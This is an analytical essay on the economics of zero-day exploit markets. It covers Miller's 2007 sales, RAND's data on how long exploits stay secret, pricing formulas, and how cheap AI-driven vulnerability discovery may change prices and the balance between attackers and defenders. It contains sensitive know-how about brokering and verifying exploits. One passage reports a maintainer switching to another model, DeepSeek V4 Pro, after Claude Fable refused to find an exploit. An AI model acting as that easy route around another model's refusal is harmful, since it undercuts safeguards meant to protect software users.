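# What vulnerability-market economics predicts about zero-day prices when AI makes discovery cheap

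## How zero-day exploits are bought and sold

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access to a computer or control over it. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it usually writes a fix, called a patch, and sends it to users. A vulnerability with no publicly released patch is called a zero-day, and so is an exploit that uses one. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the flaw.

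A person who finds a zero-day can sell it to three kinds of buyer. Software makers pay for reports through bug bounties so they can fix the flaws, and a few security firms run similar programmes. The Zero Day Initiative, for example, buys a report, passes it to the maker and protects its own customers until the flaw is fixed. Governments buy exploits to use, mostly for intelligence and military work, and often through brokers who buy them from researchers and resell them. Criminals buy them for theft and fraud. An executive at the Zero Day Initiative's parent company, quoted in The Register's *Zero-day sales not 'fair'*, called these the legitimate, grey and black markets and thought the black market would probably pay the most.

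AI systems have made the search for flaws much cheaper. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs of an Anthropic model over the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. A larger supply ought to push down the prices of zero-day exploits, but buyers pay for secrecy, and cheap discovery also changes how long a flaw stays secret and how easily two strangers can trade it.

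### Miller's two sales

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) is an early and detailed account of the trade in zero-day exploits. Charlie Miller, a researcher who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes two attempts to sell an exploit and the obstacles encountered. He did not discuss AI, so any implications for machine search are inferred from his account.

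In the summer of 2005 Miller found a flaw in a common Linux server program that an attacker could use remotely. The slides of his June 2007 talk, also titled *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, identify the program as Samba. He submitted the finding to the NSA's pre-publication review on 7 November and got clearance on 27 July 2006. A friend's company with government contacts then offered the exploit to buyers for a 10% cut. One organisation bid $10,000. On 10 August another agreed to pay Miller's asking price of $80,000 if the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed over the code the next day without payment or a signed contract. More than two weeks later the buyer was still testing it. On 28 August Miller settled for $50,000 regardless of the test results, and he was paid on 8 September.

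Miller never learned whether $80,000 was a good price. The buyer accepted it on the phone without consulting anyone, and Miller told Greenberg (2007), in *Now you can SELL security flaw*, that he knew at once he should have asked for much more. He also said of the agency, "They didn't buy it in order to patch it." The Samba patch came out on 14 May 2007, eight months after the sale.

The second sale failed. An acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint on 20 January 2007 and asked Miller for help. They approached the government on 25 January, finished the exploit on 28 January and approached security companies on 10 February. Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 and a company $20,000. Offers were as low as $5,000, and he bargained one company up from $8,000 to $12,000. Then he discovered that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after his acquaintance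 found it. Somebody else had evidently found it too. This runs against Eric Rescorla's argument that such rediscovery was vanishingly unlikely, but one case is little evidence of how often it happens.

### A perishable good with no list price

The PowerPoint case illustrates the first obstacle on Miller's list, which is that an exploit can lose all its value in a day if somebody announces the flaw or the maker patches it. The maker can also break an exploit by accident, by rebuilding the program with a new protection switched on or releasing an unrelated patch that shifts the code. The seller usually can't predict any of this and, in Miller's view, has to assume that every day is the last day the exploit will be worth anything.

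Buyers have since written contracts that let them withhold later payments if the flaw is patched. In *Hacking Team* (2015), Tsyrklevich examined the leaked emails of the Italian company of that name, which sold surveillance software to governments. One of its suppliers, the Russian freelancer Vitaliy Toropov, received about half the price up front and a quarter in each of the next two months, provided the flaw was still unpatched. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes the same split as typical of brokers. In April 2015 Toropov sold Hacking Team an exploit for the Flash media player for $39,000. A patch made it useless within a month, and he replaced it for free.

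These terms make it possible to work out what a shorter life costs the seller. If the chance of a patch in any month is *p*, the seller can expect to collect this fraction of the headline price:

0.5 + 0.25(1 − *p*) + 0.25(1 − *p*)²

For illustration, the fraction is about 96% when *p* is 5% and about 80% when *p* is 30%. Cheap discovery leads more people to search the same code, which should raise *p*. Sellers would then earn less even if headline prices did not change, and buyers would get less use for their money.

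Many people are already searching for vulnerabilities in some projects. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the open-source program rclone, said in comments quoted by Willison (2026) that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the recent reports contained something he needed to look at.

Miller's next complaint was that nobody published prices. He pieced together a list from press reports and conversations:

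| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Some exploits" | $200,000–$250,000 | A government official, on what "some people" pay |
| Significant, reliable exploit | $125,000 | A broker |
| Internet Explorer | $60,000–$120,000 | A researcher |
| Windows Vista exploit | $50,000 | An antivirus firm |
| "Weaponized exploit" | $20,000–$30,000 | A security firm |
| Purchases by the Zero Day Initiative and its rival iDefense | $2,000–$10,000 | The same security firm |
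| Exploit for a Windows image format | $4,000 | An antivirus firm |
| Microsoft Excel | At least $1,200 | An eBay auction |
| Mozilla | $500 | Mozilla's bug bounty |

This list is weak evidence of a market price. Most rows rest on one person's remark, only some of the prices are for exclusive rights, and the list mixes plain bug reports with ready-to-use exploits. For a flaw in Internet Explorer, Miller could say only that a fair price was between $5,000 and $250,000.

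Miller also listed a dozen factors that should move a price, such as how many people use the program, whether an attacker has to log in first and how reliably the exploit works. Another is how hard the flaw is to find. He included difficulty as a proxy for how long it will take somebody else to find the same flaw, not as a way to reward effort.

That stand-in works only while everybody searches with similar tools. The OpenBSD flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so a buyer might reasonably have expected it to stay hidden for several more. The run that found it cost under $50, although Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. If Miller is right about why buyers pay more for flaws that are hard to find, cheap discovery lowers both the cost of finding a flaw and the value of owning it, at least where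 other people have an equally good model. Flaws that the models miss would remain as scarce as before.

Sellers also had trouble finding buyers. Few buyers advertised, and Miller relied on cold calls and friends of friends. Adriel Desautels, who brokered such deals, told him that a high-end sale usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Checking a buyer was just as hard, and it has not become much easier. DeSombre Bernsen told the Lawfare podcast in 2025 that middlemen sell to other middlemen, so a researcher without government contacts may not know who will end up using the exploit.

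A two-month search for a buyer is tolerable if the flaw is likely to stay secret for years. If cheap discovery cuts that time to months, the search uses up much of the secrecy the buyer would be paying for. Sellers with a regular customer would then have a larger advantage over newcomers, and buyers would have more reason to look for flaws themselves.

### Proving a secret without giving it away

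A buyer wants proof before paying, and the only full proof is the exploit itself. A demonstration on the seller's machine could be rigged, and one on the buyer's machine would let the buyer record the attack. Miller points out that a sales pitch alone may give away the secret. If the seller mentions that a flaw in the file server WU-FTPD is a stack overflow (a common memory error) and needs no login, the buyer only has to read the small amount of code that runs before login. If the seller says that the flaw affects every version after 3.21a, the buyer can look at what changed in that version.

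One of Miller's partial remedies was to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a text. Miller posted the hash to a public mailing list, hidden in a bogus message, while the Samba buyer was still testing his code. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from a hash, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the hash and confirm that the author had the text on the date the hash was posted. Carlini and colleagues use hashes in the same way for flaws they cannot yet disclose. A hash can establish who knew about a flaw first, but a buyer cannot use it to check that an exploit works.

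Miller proposed that the buyer and seller meet in person to test the exploit. The buyer brings installation discs and sets up the target on the seller's hardware, the seller attacks it over a direct cable, and the seller takes the hardware home. If the buyer still cheats, the seller can threaten to publish the flaw, which would make it worthless to both.

A public test of the problem came within weeks of Miller's talk. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reported that WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss auction site for zero-days, opened on 3 July 2007 with four flaws on offer. One was in an encryption plugin for the webmail program SquirrelMail. The listing disclosed little beyond its type, a command injection, which lets an attacker slip system commands into a program's input. On 6 July Miller (2007) wrote to a mailing list that he had found the flaw's likely location after ten minutes with the code, though he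 had not installed the plugin to check. *SquirrelMail GPG Plugin vuln* (Esser, 2007) described another way in, which Esser found by searching for a few risky function calls, and a new version of the plugin blocked it on 8 July. Neither man could be sure that he had found the flaw on sale, but Miller told Vaas that its sellers would now get nothing.

A hint gives away more when the rest of the search is easy. Miller (2007), in *SquirrelMail GPG Plugin vuln*, thought he could rediscover the SquirrelMail flaw in an hour, but if he heard only that somebody had a remote exploit for IIS, Microsoft's web server, he might never find it. This suggests that, leaving delay aside, a buyer who has heard the pitch will pay no more than the exploit is worth to him, and no more than it would cost him to find the flaw using the pitch. For IIS in 2007, the search would have cost too much to limit the price,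 but AI agents reduce that cost.

Reports from August and September 2026 describe two findings by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy saw automated probes reach a website about ten minutes after a patch went up for discussion. A patch reveals a lot, since it points to the faulty code. The second finding is closer to Miller's problem, because Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", as he wrote in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

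This is one maintainer's experience with open-source code, and he already knew there was a flaw to find. It does not show that an agent could get from a one-line description to a working exploit for a well-defended phone. But brokers have circulated descriptions much more detailed than a rumour. In 2014 the broker Netragard emailed its clients a catalogue in which one entry gave the type of memory error in Flash, its age (seven years) and the operating systems affected. Tsyrklevich remarked of a later entry that a reader might be able to reverse-engineer some of the bugs from the description. A client with capable agents could use such a catalogue as a list of places to search. Brokers would then have to tell their clients less, which would make a high price harder to justify.

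Automation could also make exploits easier to trade by making them easier to check. Miller thought the market badly needed a trusted third party to ensure that the seller got paid and the buyer got the goods, but in 2007 he could find none. Much of that job could now be automated. With the help of a standard tool that detects memory errors, Carlini and colleagues confirmed that all 112 bugs an earlier Anthropic model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Expert reviewers gave the same severity rating as the newer model in 89% of 198 reports. An intermediary could run a submitted exploit on a clean copy of the target and tell the buyer only whether it worked.

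The gain would go mainly to unknown sellers, since established traders have for years worked around the problem by relying on trust. Toropov let Hacking Team test his first exploit remotely for three days, trusting the company not to cheat him. Dave Aitel, whose firm Immunity bought vulnerabilities, told Vaas that it relied on getting to know its suppliers. If strangers could sell as easily as Toropov did, more exploits would reach the market, which should lower prices even though each newcomer would get better terms. Someone would still have to trust the intermediary with the code, and automatic checks work less well on logic flaws, where the program does the wrong thing without any memory error that a tool could detect.

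### Exclusivity

An intermediary can confirm that an exploit works, but not that nobody else has it. The last obstacle Miller describes is exclusivity. Sellers who promise it get the largest payments, but they still know the flaw after handing over the code. Aitel said of his firm's experience with such promises, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Miller's buyer warned him that even showing the Samba flaw to the bounty programmes would lower its value, because more people would know about it.

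The Hacking Team emails show how much more sellers asked for exclusivity. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, which Tsyrklevich takes as a sign that he often resold the non-exclusive exploits. Another broker asked $105,000 for a Firefox exploit with exclusivity and $84,000 without it, a discount of only 20%.

A government can lose exclusive use of an exploit even when it had the exploit built to order. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole at least eight exploits reserved for the United States and its allies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage*. US Treasury officials say the Russian broker Operation Zero bought them and resold them. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone, partly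 because researchers increasingly find the same bugs independently.

Cheap discovery would weaken the promise of exclusivity even if every seller kept it, because a third party with a good model could find the flaw without any leak. It would also make cheating harder to prove. Miller noted that a contract can require a refund if the seller reveals the flaw, but that the buyer would struggle to prove he had. When many agents might have found the same flaw, a dishonest seller can claim that one of them did. The extra payment for exclusivity should therefore shrink for flaws that widely available models can find, and buyers would have reason to keep paying it only for exploits they believe those models cannot find.

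## How long an exploit stays secret, and what that does to its price

Miller warned that an exploit could lose its value overnight, but he had no way of knowing how long one usually lasts. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later obtained better evidence from the records of a private group that builds exploits. RAND's report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

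### The lives of 207 exploits

The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and omit another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to include. Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's lifetime from the day BUSBY found the underlying flaw to the day somebody else made the flaw public, with or without a patch.

Many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so how long they would stay secret was unknown. Leaving them out would have made the typical period of secrecy look shorter than it was. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It counts each exploit that was still secret for the time it had stayed secret so far. They applied it to the 127 exploits that had a known start date and were clearly either secret or public. Of these, 63 had become public.

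*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates that a quarter of exploits become public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stay secret for more than 9.5 years. Calculating an average meant extending the curve past the end of the data, which the study did by assuming a constant hazard rate, the chance per year that a flaw still secret becomes public. It estimated this rate at 0.145, which gives an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

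A constant rate fits the later years better than the early ones. At 0.145 per year, about 87% of exploits should stay secret through their first year, but in the data only 79% did. The average rate therefore understates the risk that a new exploit will be exposed in its first year, which is when a buyer is most likely to use it.

Ablon and Bogart also looked at whether the type of flaw, the platform or other features predicted how long an exploit would last. They found no statistically significant differences, though the sample was small. Exploits for open-source and closed-source software had almost the same average life, 6.5 and 6.9 years. A buyer in 2016 therefore had little basis for expecting one kind of exploit to last longer and paying more for it.

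These data come from one supplier and cover only public rediscovery. If a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret, the exploit still counts as alive, even though its owner has lost exclusivity. The survival analysis also leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions after the maker rewrote the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost more exploits to such rewrites than to rediscovery. The 0.145 figure is therefore too low for a buyer whose targets keep their software up to date.

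Exploits that are bought and sold may also have shorter lifespans. BUSBY bought the flaws for nine of its exploits from outside researchers. Two of these exploits stopped working when the code was rewritten, and the other seven became public after an average of 521 days. None of those seven is among the 127. Seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they are the closest match in the data to the market Miller described.

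### Why the rediscovery rates disagree

The figure people usually quote from the RAND study is much lower than 0.145. Ablon and Bogart imagined an agency that reviews its stockpile once a year and discards whatever has become public. The median share discarded each year was 5.76%. With a review every 90 days, the median was 0.87%.

The yearly share is lower than the hazard rate partly because the stockpile includes exploits that the survival analysis leaves out. Some of these target products their makers have abandoned, so no patch will ever come, and BUSBY had not yet confirmed the status of others. The median also gives no extra weight to unusually bad years. The hazard rate is the 63 deaths divided by the combined lifetimes of the 127 exploits, about 434 years. It is the better measure for pricing a single exploit that is still secret.

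Ablon and Bogart also report that about 40% of the exploits had become public over the 14 years. Dividing this share by 14 does not give a yearly risk, because some exploits in the collection were more than ten years old and others were quite new. Excluding the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself, the share is 36%.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery. They examined 2,679 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. They had published rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers in an earlier version, but corrected them after finding, among other errors, that some Chrome duplicates came from Google's own testing system or from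 one person reporting twice.

Their method misses slow rediscoveries because it counts duplicates only between the first report and the public patch, after which few people bother to report the flaw. On the other hand, it covers many bugs that no intelligence agency would want, and people seem to rediscover minor bugs more often than serious ones. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues a duplicate rate of 16.9% for its most severe bugs and 28.1% for the next tier.

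Earlier estimates of the rediscovery rate were lower. Andy Ozment found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. In 2013, Matthew Finifter and colleagues put the rate for Chrome at 4.6%. None of these rates is a yearly hazard for secret exploits, so RAND's 0.145 remains the best starting point for the kind of exploit governments buy.

### Pricing a secret that may not last

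A simple formula can turn a hazard rate into a price. It is an illustration and comes from neither study. Suppose that access to a target is worth *v* a year to the buyer, and that the access becomes worthless once the flaw is public. With a hazard rate *h*, the chance that the flaw is still secret after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). With a discount rate *r*, a dollar received then is worth e^(−*rt*) today. Adding up all future years gives the value of the exploit:

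V = *v* / (*r* + *h*)

With a discount rate of 10% and RAND's hazard of 0.145, an exploit is worth 4.08*v*. Doubling the hazard to 0.29 lowers the value to 2.56*v*, and a hazard of 1, which means an average life of one year, lowers it to 0.91*v*.

A buyer who needs access only briefly loses less. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months. A single year of access is worth 0.89*v*, 0.83*v* and 0.61*v* at the three hazards. Raising the hazard from the lowest of these to 1 therefore removes about a third of the exploit's value to this buyer, compared with more than three quarters for a buyer who hoped to keep it indefinitely.

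V is the most a buyer should pay. In the long run, the least a seller can accept is the cost of making the exploit. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour part of that cost, assuming a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads. Developers told them that finding a flaw takes about a month. In BUSBY's records, building the exploit then took a median of 22 days, with a range of 1 to 955. Converted to working days, this comes to $29,915 per exploit, of which about 58% is discovery. The figure leaves out equipment and failed searches, and most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000.

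If AI made discovery free and changed nothing else, the labour cost would fall to $12,656. But a buyer who wants lasting access has to replace each exploit when it dies. If an exploit costs *c*, lasting access costs *c*(*r* + *h*) a year, where *cr* is the return on the money tied up and *ch* is the expected cost of replacements.

| Hazard rate | Average life | Most a buyer would pay | Yearly cost of access, old labour cost | Yearly cost of access, free discovery |
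|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 6.9 years | 4.08*v* | $7,329 | $3,101 |
| 0.29 | 3.4 years | 2.56*v* | $11,667 | $4,936 |
| 0.48 | 2.1 years | 1.72*v* | $17,351 | $7,341 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.91*v* | $32,906 | $13,922 |

Before AI, lasting access cost about $7,330 a year in labour. With free discovery and a doubled hazard, it would cost $4,936. The saving disappears at a hazard of about 0.48. At a hazard of 1, a year of access costs almost twice as much as before AI, even though each exploit costs 58% less to make. An agency that valued access to a target at $10,000 a year would have paid for it before AI, but would not at a hazard of 1.

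This result depends on competition keeping prices close to cost. A seller with the only exploit for a target could charge the full V. A year of access would then cost *v* regardless of the hazard, because at a higher hazard the buyer would pay less for each exploit but buy more often.

Herr and colleagues suggest that faster rediscovery might even raise a flaw's value by making flaws scarcer. In the formula, a higher hazard lowers V unless *v* also rises. That could happen if the buyer lost other ways into the target, making the remaining one more useful.

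Existing contracts would shift little of the extra risk to sellers. Under the terms Toropov gave Hacking Team, with half the price up front and the rest over two months, a seller could expect to collect about 99% of the price at a hazard of 0.145 and 94% at a hazard of 1. Buyers who expect exploits to be short-lived would have to negotiate lower prices or longer payment periods.

The break-even point also depends on exploits costing as much to build as they did in RAND's data. If AI halved that cost as well, access would stay cheaper than before until the hazard reached about 1.06. If AI cut it by 90%, the break-even hazard would be about 5.7, which means an average life of nine weeks. Madhavapeddy's experience with agents that could find an exploit from a rough description suggests this cost is falling, at least for open-source code.

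Some of the work may be harder to speed up. BUSBY's two slowest exploits took two years or more because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the lab but failed in the field. Delays also matter more when exploits stop working sooner. If a replacement takes 22 days to build, a buyer without a spare has no access about 1% of the time at the old hazard and 6% at a hazard of 1 per year. Keeping spares avoids these interruptions, but a spare can stop working before it is needed.

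### When everyone searches with the same models

Ablon and Bogart offer a reason why so few of BUSBY's flaws became public each year. People who look for flaws to use privately may use different techniques from people who report them. Researchers who read code by hand often find different flaws from those who use fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of junk input to make it crash. But Ablon and Bogart add that several researchers using the same technique could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

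A widely used AI model could shorten the time a flaw stays secret, even if the flaw is very hard for people to see. If each run of the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain flaw, somebody who pays for a thousand runs has a 63% chance of finding it. Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which many companies and most governments could afford.

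A shared model would also make exploits die in groups, because when a better model comes out, everyone who uses it gains the same new ability at about the same time. RAND's data already show a milder version of this, since a public flaw draws other researchers to the surrounding code. Of BUSBY's 24 exploits for flaws close to ones that became public, more than half had died. Spare exploits for one target give less protection if they all rely on flaws in the same part of the code.

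d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that this has already changed the market. Claudia d'Antoine is the chief executive of Margin Research, a security research firm. The name "half-day" plays on "n-day", the trade's term for a flaw that is already public. A half-day is an exploit the maker doesn't know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that the buyer should expect it to die soon. For a short time it is as useful as any other zero-day. In terms of the formula, *v* stays the same and *h* goes up.

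d'Antoine concludes that sellers will have to produce and deliver exploits much faster, and that the days of the carefully handmade exploit are "dead or numbered". There is also a risk that the search itself gives the flaw away, if a researcher uses a tool that belongs to an adversary. These are the views of somebody who knows the trade and works in it. The main evidence offered is a steep rise in the number of published vulnerabilities. d'Antoine concedes that this does not correspond perfectly to the number of useful exploits, but considers it a fair sign that half-days are becoming more common.

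### Duplicate reports in 2026

Reports of the same flaw from unconnected people are a better test, and several open-source projects described a sharp rise in them during 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by spring 2026, most of them correct. He said the list now received duplicate reports daily, with two people finding the same bug, which had never happened before.

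At the end of April, another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, wrote in a security mailing list thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, blamed such duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

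Only one developer in the thread estimated how common duplicate reports are. Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, where Miller found his flaw, said that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. Herr and colleagues had measured 10.8% to 21.9% for their three largest projects in much the same way. But Bagnall's figure is an impression, there is no earlier rate for Samba to compare it with, and it presumably includes minor bugs. Bugcrowd's rates for its middle tiers were already above 25% before AI models could do this work. So the speed at which duplicates arrive is stronger evidence of a change than the share of bugs reported more than once.

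By contrast, ROI AI (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, wrote in the same thread that it had seen little evidence of duplicates after sending about a dozen reports to one major project. If Samba's rate applied there, roughly a quarter of reports would repeat an earlier one, and the chance of no duplicates among twelve reports would be only about 3%. The project may attract fewer searchers than Samba, or its maintainers may not yet have compared the reports.

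The growth in published flaws allows a rough guess at the hazard rate for secret exploits, which duplicate reports do not provide. According to TechSpot (2026), developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities in each Linux kernel release, up from about 500. In RAND's data, Linux exploits lived 8.6 years on average, a hazard of 0.116 a year. If that hazard rose in proportion to the number of flaws found, it would now be about 0.46, just below the point at which free discovery stops saving the buyer money. That is probably too high for the best exploits, since many of the extra flaws are likely to be easy ones.

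Maintainers' response has further shortened the time an exploit stays secret. They used to keep most reported flaws under embargo, a period of silence while they prepared a fix. Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the thread for refusing embargoes on flaws that AI finds, because "you do not know who else may have used the same tool". Tarreau proposed new guidance on AI-assisted reports in *Documentation*, and the kernel project's final rules now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Anyone secretly holding an exploit for such a bug now loses the secret on the day somebody reports it, instead of when the embargo ends.

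All these figures come from open-source projects and from people who report what they find. Exploits for closed systems, or for flaws that current models miss, may still last for years. To a buyer who wants lasting access, an exploit with a hazard of 0.145 is worth about four and a half times as much as one with a hazard of 1, even if both give entry to the same system. RAND found no feature that predicted a long life. Sellers may now be able to offer one if they can show that the public models have searched the same code many times without finding the flaw.

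## Whether cheaper discovery favours attackers or defenders

AI helps attackers find more flaws, but it helps defenders remove them too, so the supply of working exploits could rise or fall. Security economists studied this question long before AI models could search code.

### One attacker against a government

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave a simple version of the problem in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposed that Windows 2000 has a million bugs and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

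In Anderson's example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Anderson writes that Brian, the defender, finds 100,000 a year but has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both results are ten times too high for the inputs. Brian tests for ten million hours a year, so he should find about 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. The correction strengthens Anderson's point that Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and still probably misses the one bug Paddy has.

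Anderson considered three ways the defender's position might improve. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 helpers, but attack still takes far fewer resources than defence. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or the maker could keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

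Now suppose that AI makes both men's searches *k* times as productive. This extension is an illustration and not part of Anderson's paper. Paddy finds *k* bugs a year instead of one. If *d* is Brian's original chance of having found any given bug, his chance of missing it is now about e^(−*dk*). The number of Paddy's bugs that are still secret at the end of the year is then

S = *k* × e^(−*dk*)

| Speed-up *k* | Secret bugs if *d* = 10% (Anderson's printed figure) | Secret bugs if *d* = 1% (corrected figure) |
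|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 37 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 3.4 |

As discovery speeds up, the supply of secret bugs rises and then collapses. It peaks when *k* equals 1/*d*, which is a tenfold speed-up with Anderson's printed figure and a hundredfold speed-up with the corrected figure. The weaker the defender is initially, the more discovery can speed up before the supply starts to fall.

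The collapse depends on assuming that both sides get the same speed-up and search in the same way, that Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it, and that nobody writes new code. If only Paddy has AI, his secret bugs increase in proportion to *k*, whereas they dwindle from the start if only Brian has it. The example also assumes every bug is equally hard to find, and changing that assumption changes the result.

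### When search gets easier for both sides

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) uses a more realistic mix of easy and hard bugs. Anderson wanted to know whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders, but the argument applies to anything that makes bugs easier to find.

Testers find the easiest bugs first, so each further hour of testing turns up fewer bugs. In a large system, after *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next hour reveals a bug is about K/*t*, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Suppose a new tool makes searching *k* times as fast. If defenders have done all their testing with the tool, they have put in the equivalent of *kt* hours, and an attacker without it would have only a K/(*kt*) chance of finding a bug each hour. An attacker with the tool also searches *k* times as fast, so the chance is *k*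 × K/(*kt*) = K/*t*, the same as before either side had the tool.

With this mix of bugs, the supply of exploits does not collapse either, because there is always a harder bug left to find. If A is the total search effort attackers have put in and D is the total for defenders, attackers know K × ln(1 + A/D) bugs that defenders don't. This formula extends Anderson's model and does not appear in the paper. Multiplying both efforts by the same amount leaves the number of bugs unchanged, so AI would raise or lower the supply only by helping one side more than the other.

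Helping attackers and defenders equally does not make them evenly matched. Anderson still thought that a large number of rare bugs favours attackers like Paddy. The paper also lists several conditions that break the symmetry, and most of them apply to AI.

The result takes time to hold because defenders did all their past testing without the better tool. Suppose they have tested a program for ten years and both sides then get a tool that is 100 times as productive. On the first day, attackers find bugs 100 times as fast as before. After defenders have searched with the tool for a year, attackers still find bugs about nine times as fast as they did before the tool arrived. Defenders can shorten this period by spending heavily in the first few weeks, or avoid part of it by getting the tool before attackers do.

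Vendors may also be slow to fix the flaws they learn about. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes which found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Finally, the two sides may search in different places. Anderson doubted that volunteers would check the Linux drivers for smartcards as carefully as an enemy government might. AI could narrow this gap, since searching dull code with a model costs no more than searching interesting code. But AI may not find the same flaws as people do. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google researchers found AI-discovered flaws more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Some flaws that attackers found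 by older methods may therefore remain usable even after defenders have searched the same program with AI.

### Whether bugs run out

Fixing bugs is worth more if the supply of bugs is limited. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), a survey by Anderson and Tyler Moore, describes a dispute over this between Rescorla and Ozment. Rescorla argued that when software has many hidden flaws, removing one does little to reduce an attacker's chance of finding another. Since patches also reveal flaws to attackers, he opposed disclosure and frequent patching unless other people were likely to find the same flaws.

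Ozment found that flaws in a free version of the Unix operating system were likely to be rediscovered independently. He and Stuart Schechter also found that researchers disclosed new flaws in the unchanged core of that system at a falling rate over six years. Anderson and Moore took these findings as a sign that disclosure can improve security in the long run.

A falling rate may only mean that people have found most of what their current methods can find. In a project that began in February 2026, the Firefox team searched nearly 6,000 files with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed 22 security bugs, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026). The newer Claude Mythos Preview then found 271, which Mozilla fixed in the April release. The two searches may have differed in scope, but a twelvefold increase suggests that the earlier model had missed many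 bugs. If so, a better model can find many more flaws even after an earlier one has stopped finding them.

This supports Rescorla's view that plenty of flaws remain, but not his advice. He made an exception for flaws that others would find anyway, and the duplicate reports that Linux and Samba developers described in 2026 suggest that many flaws now fall under that exception.

Software makers also need a reason to fix their products. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Customers won't pay extra for security they can't check, so makers gain more by releasing early and adding features. Public disclosure puts some pressure on makers to fix flaws. Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues, who found that makers released fixes faster after public disclosure. Attacks also increased, though the number of reported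 flaws fell over time.

Anderson and Moore hoped markets could make security easier to measure. If researchers sell flaws openly, the price shows roughly what it costs to find one, and a program whose flaws cost more is probably more secure. But the two firms openly buying flaws in 2006, iDefense and TippingPoint, didn't publish their prices. They also had a reason to leak flaws, since attacks on non-subscribers would make their subscriptions more valuable.

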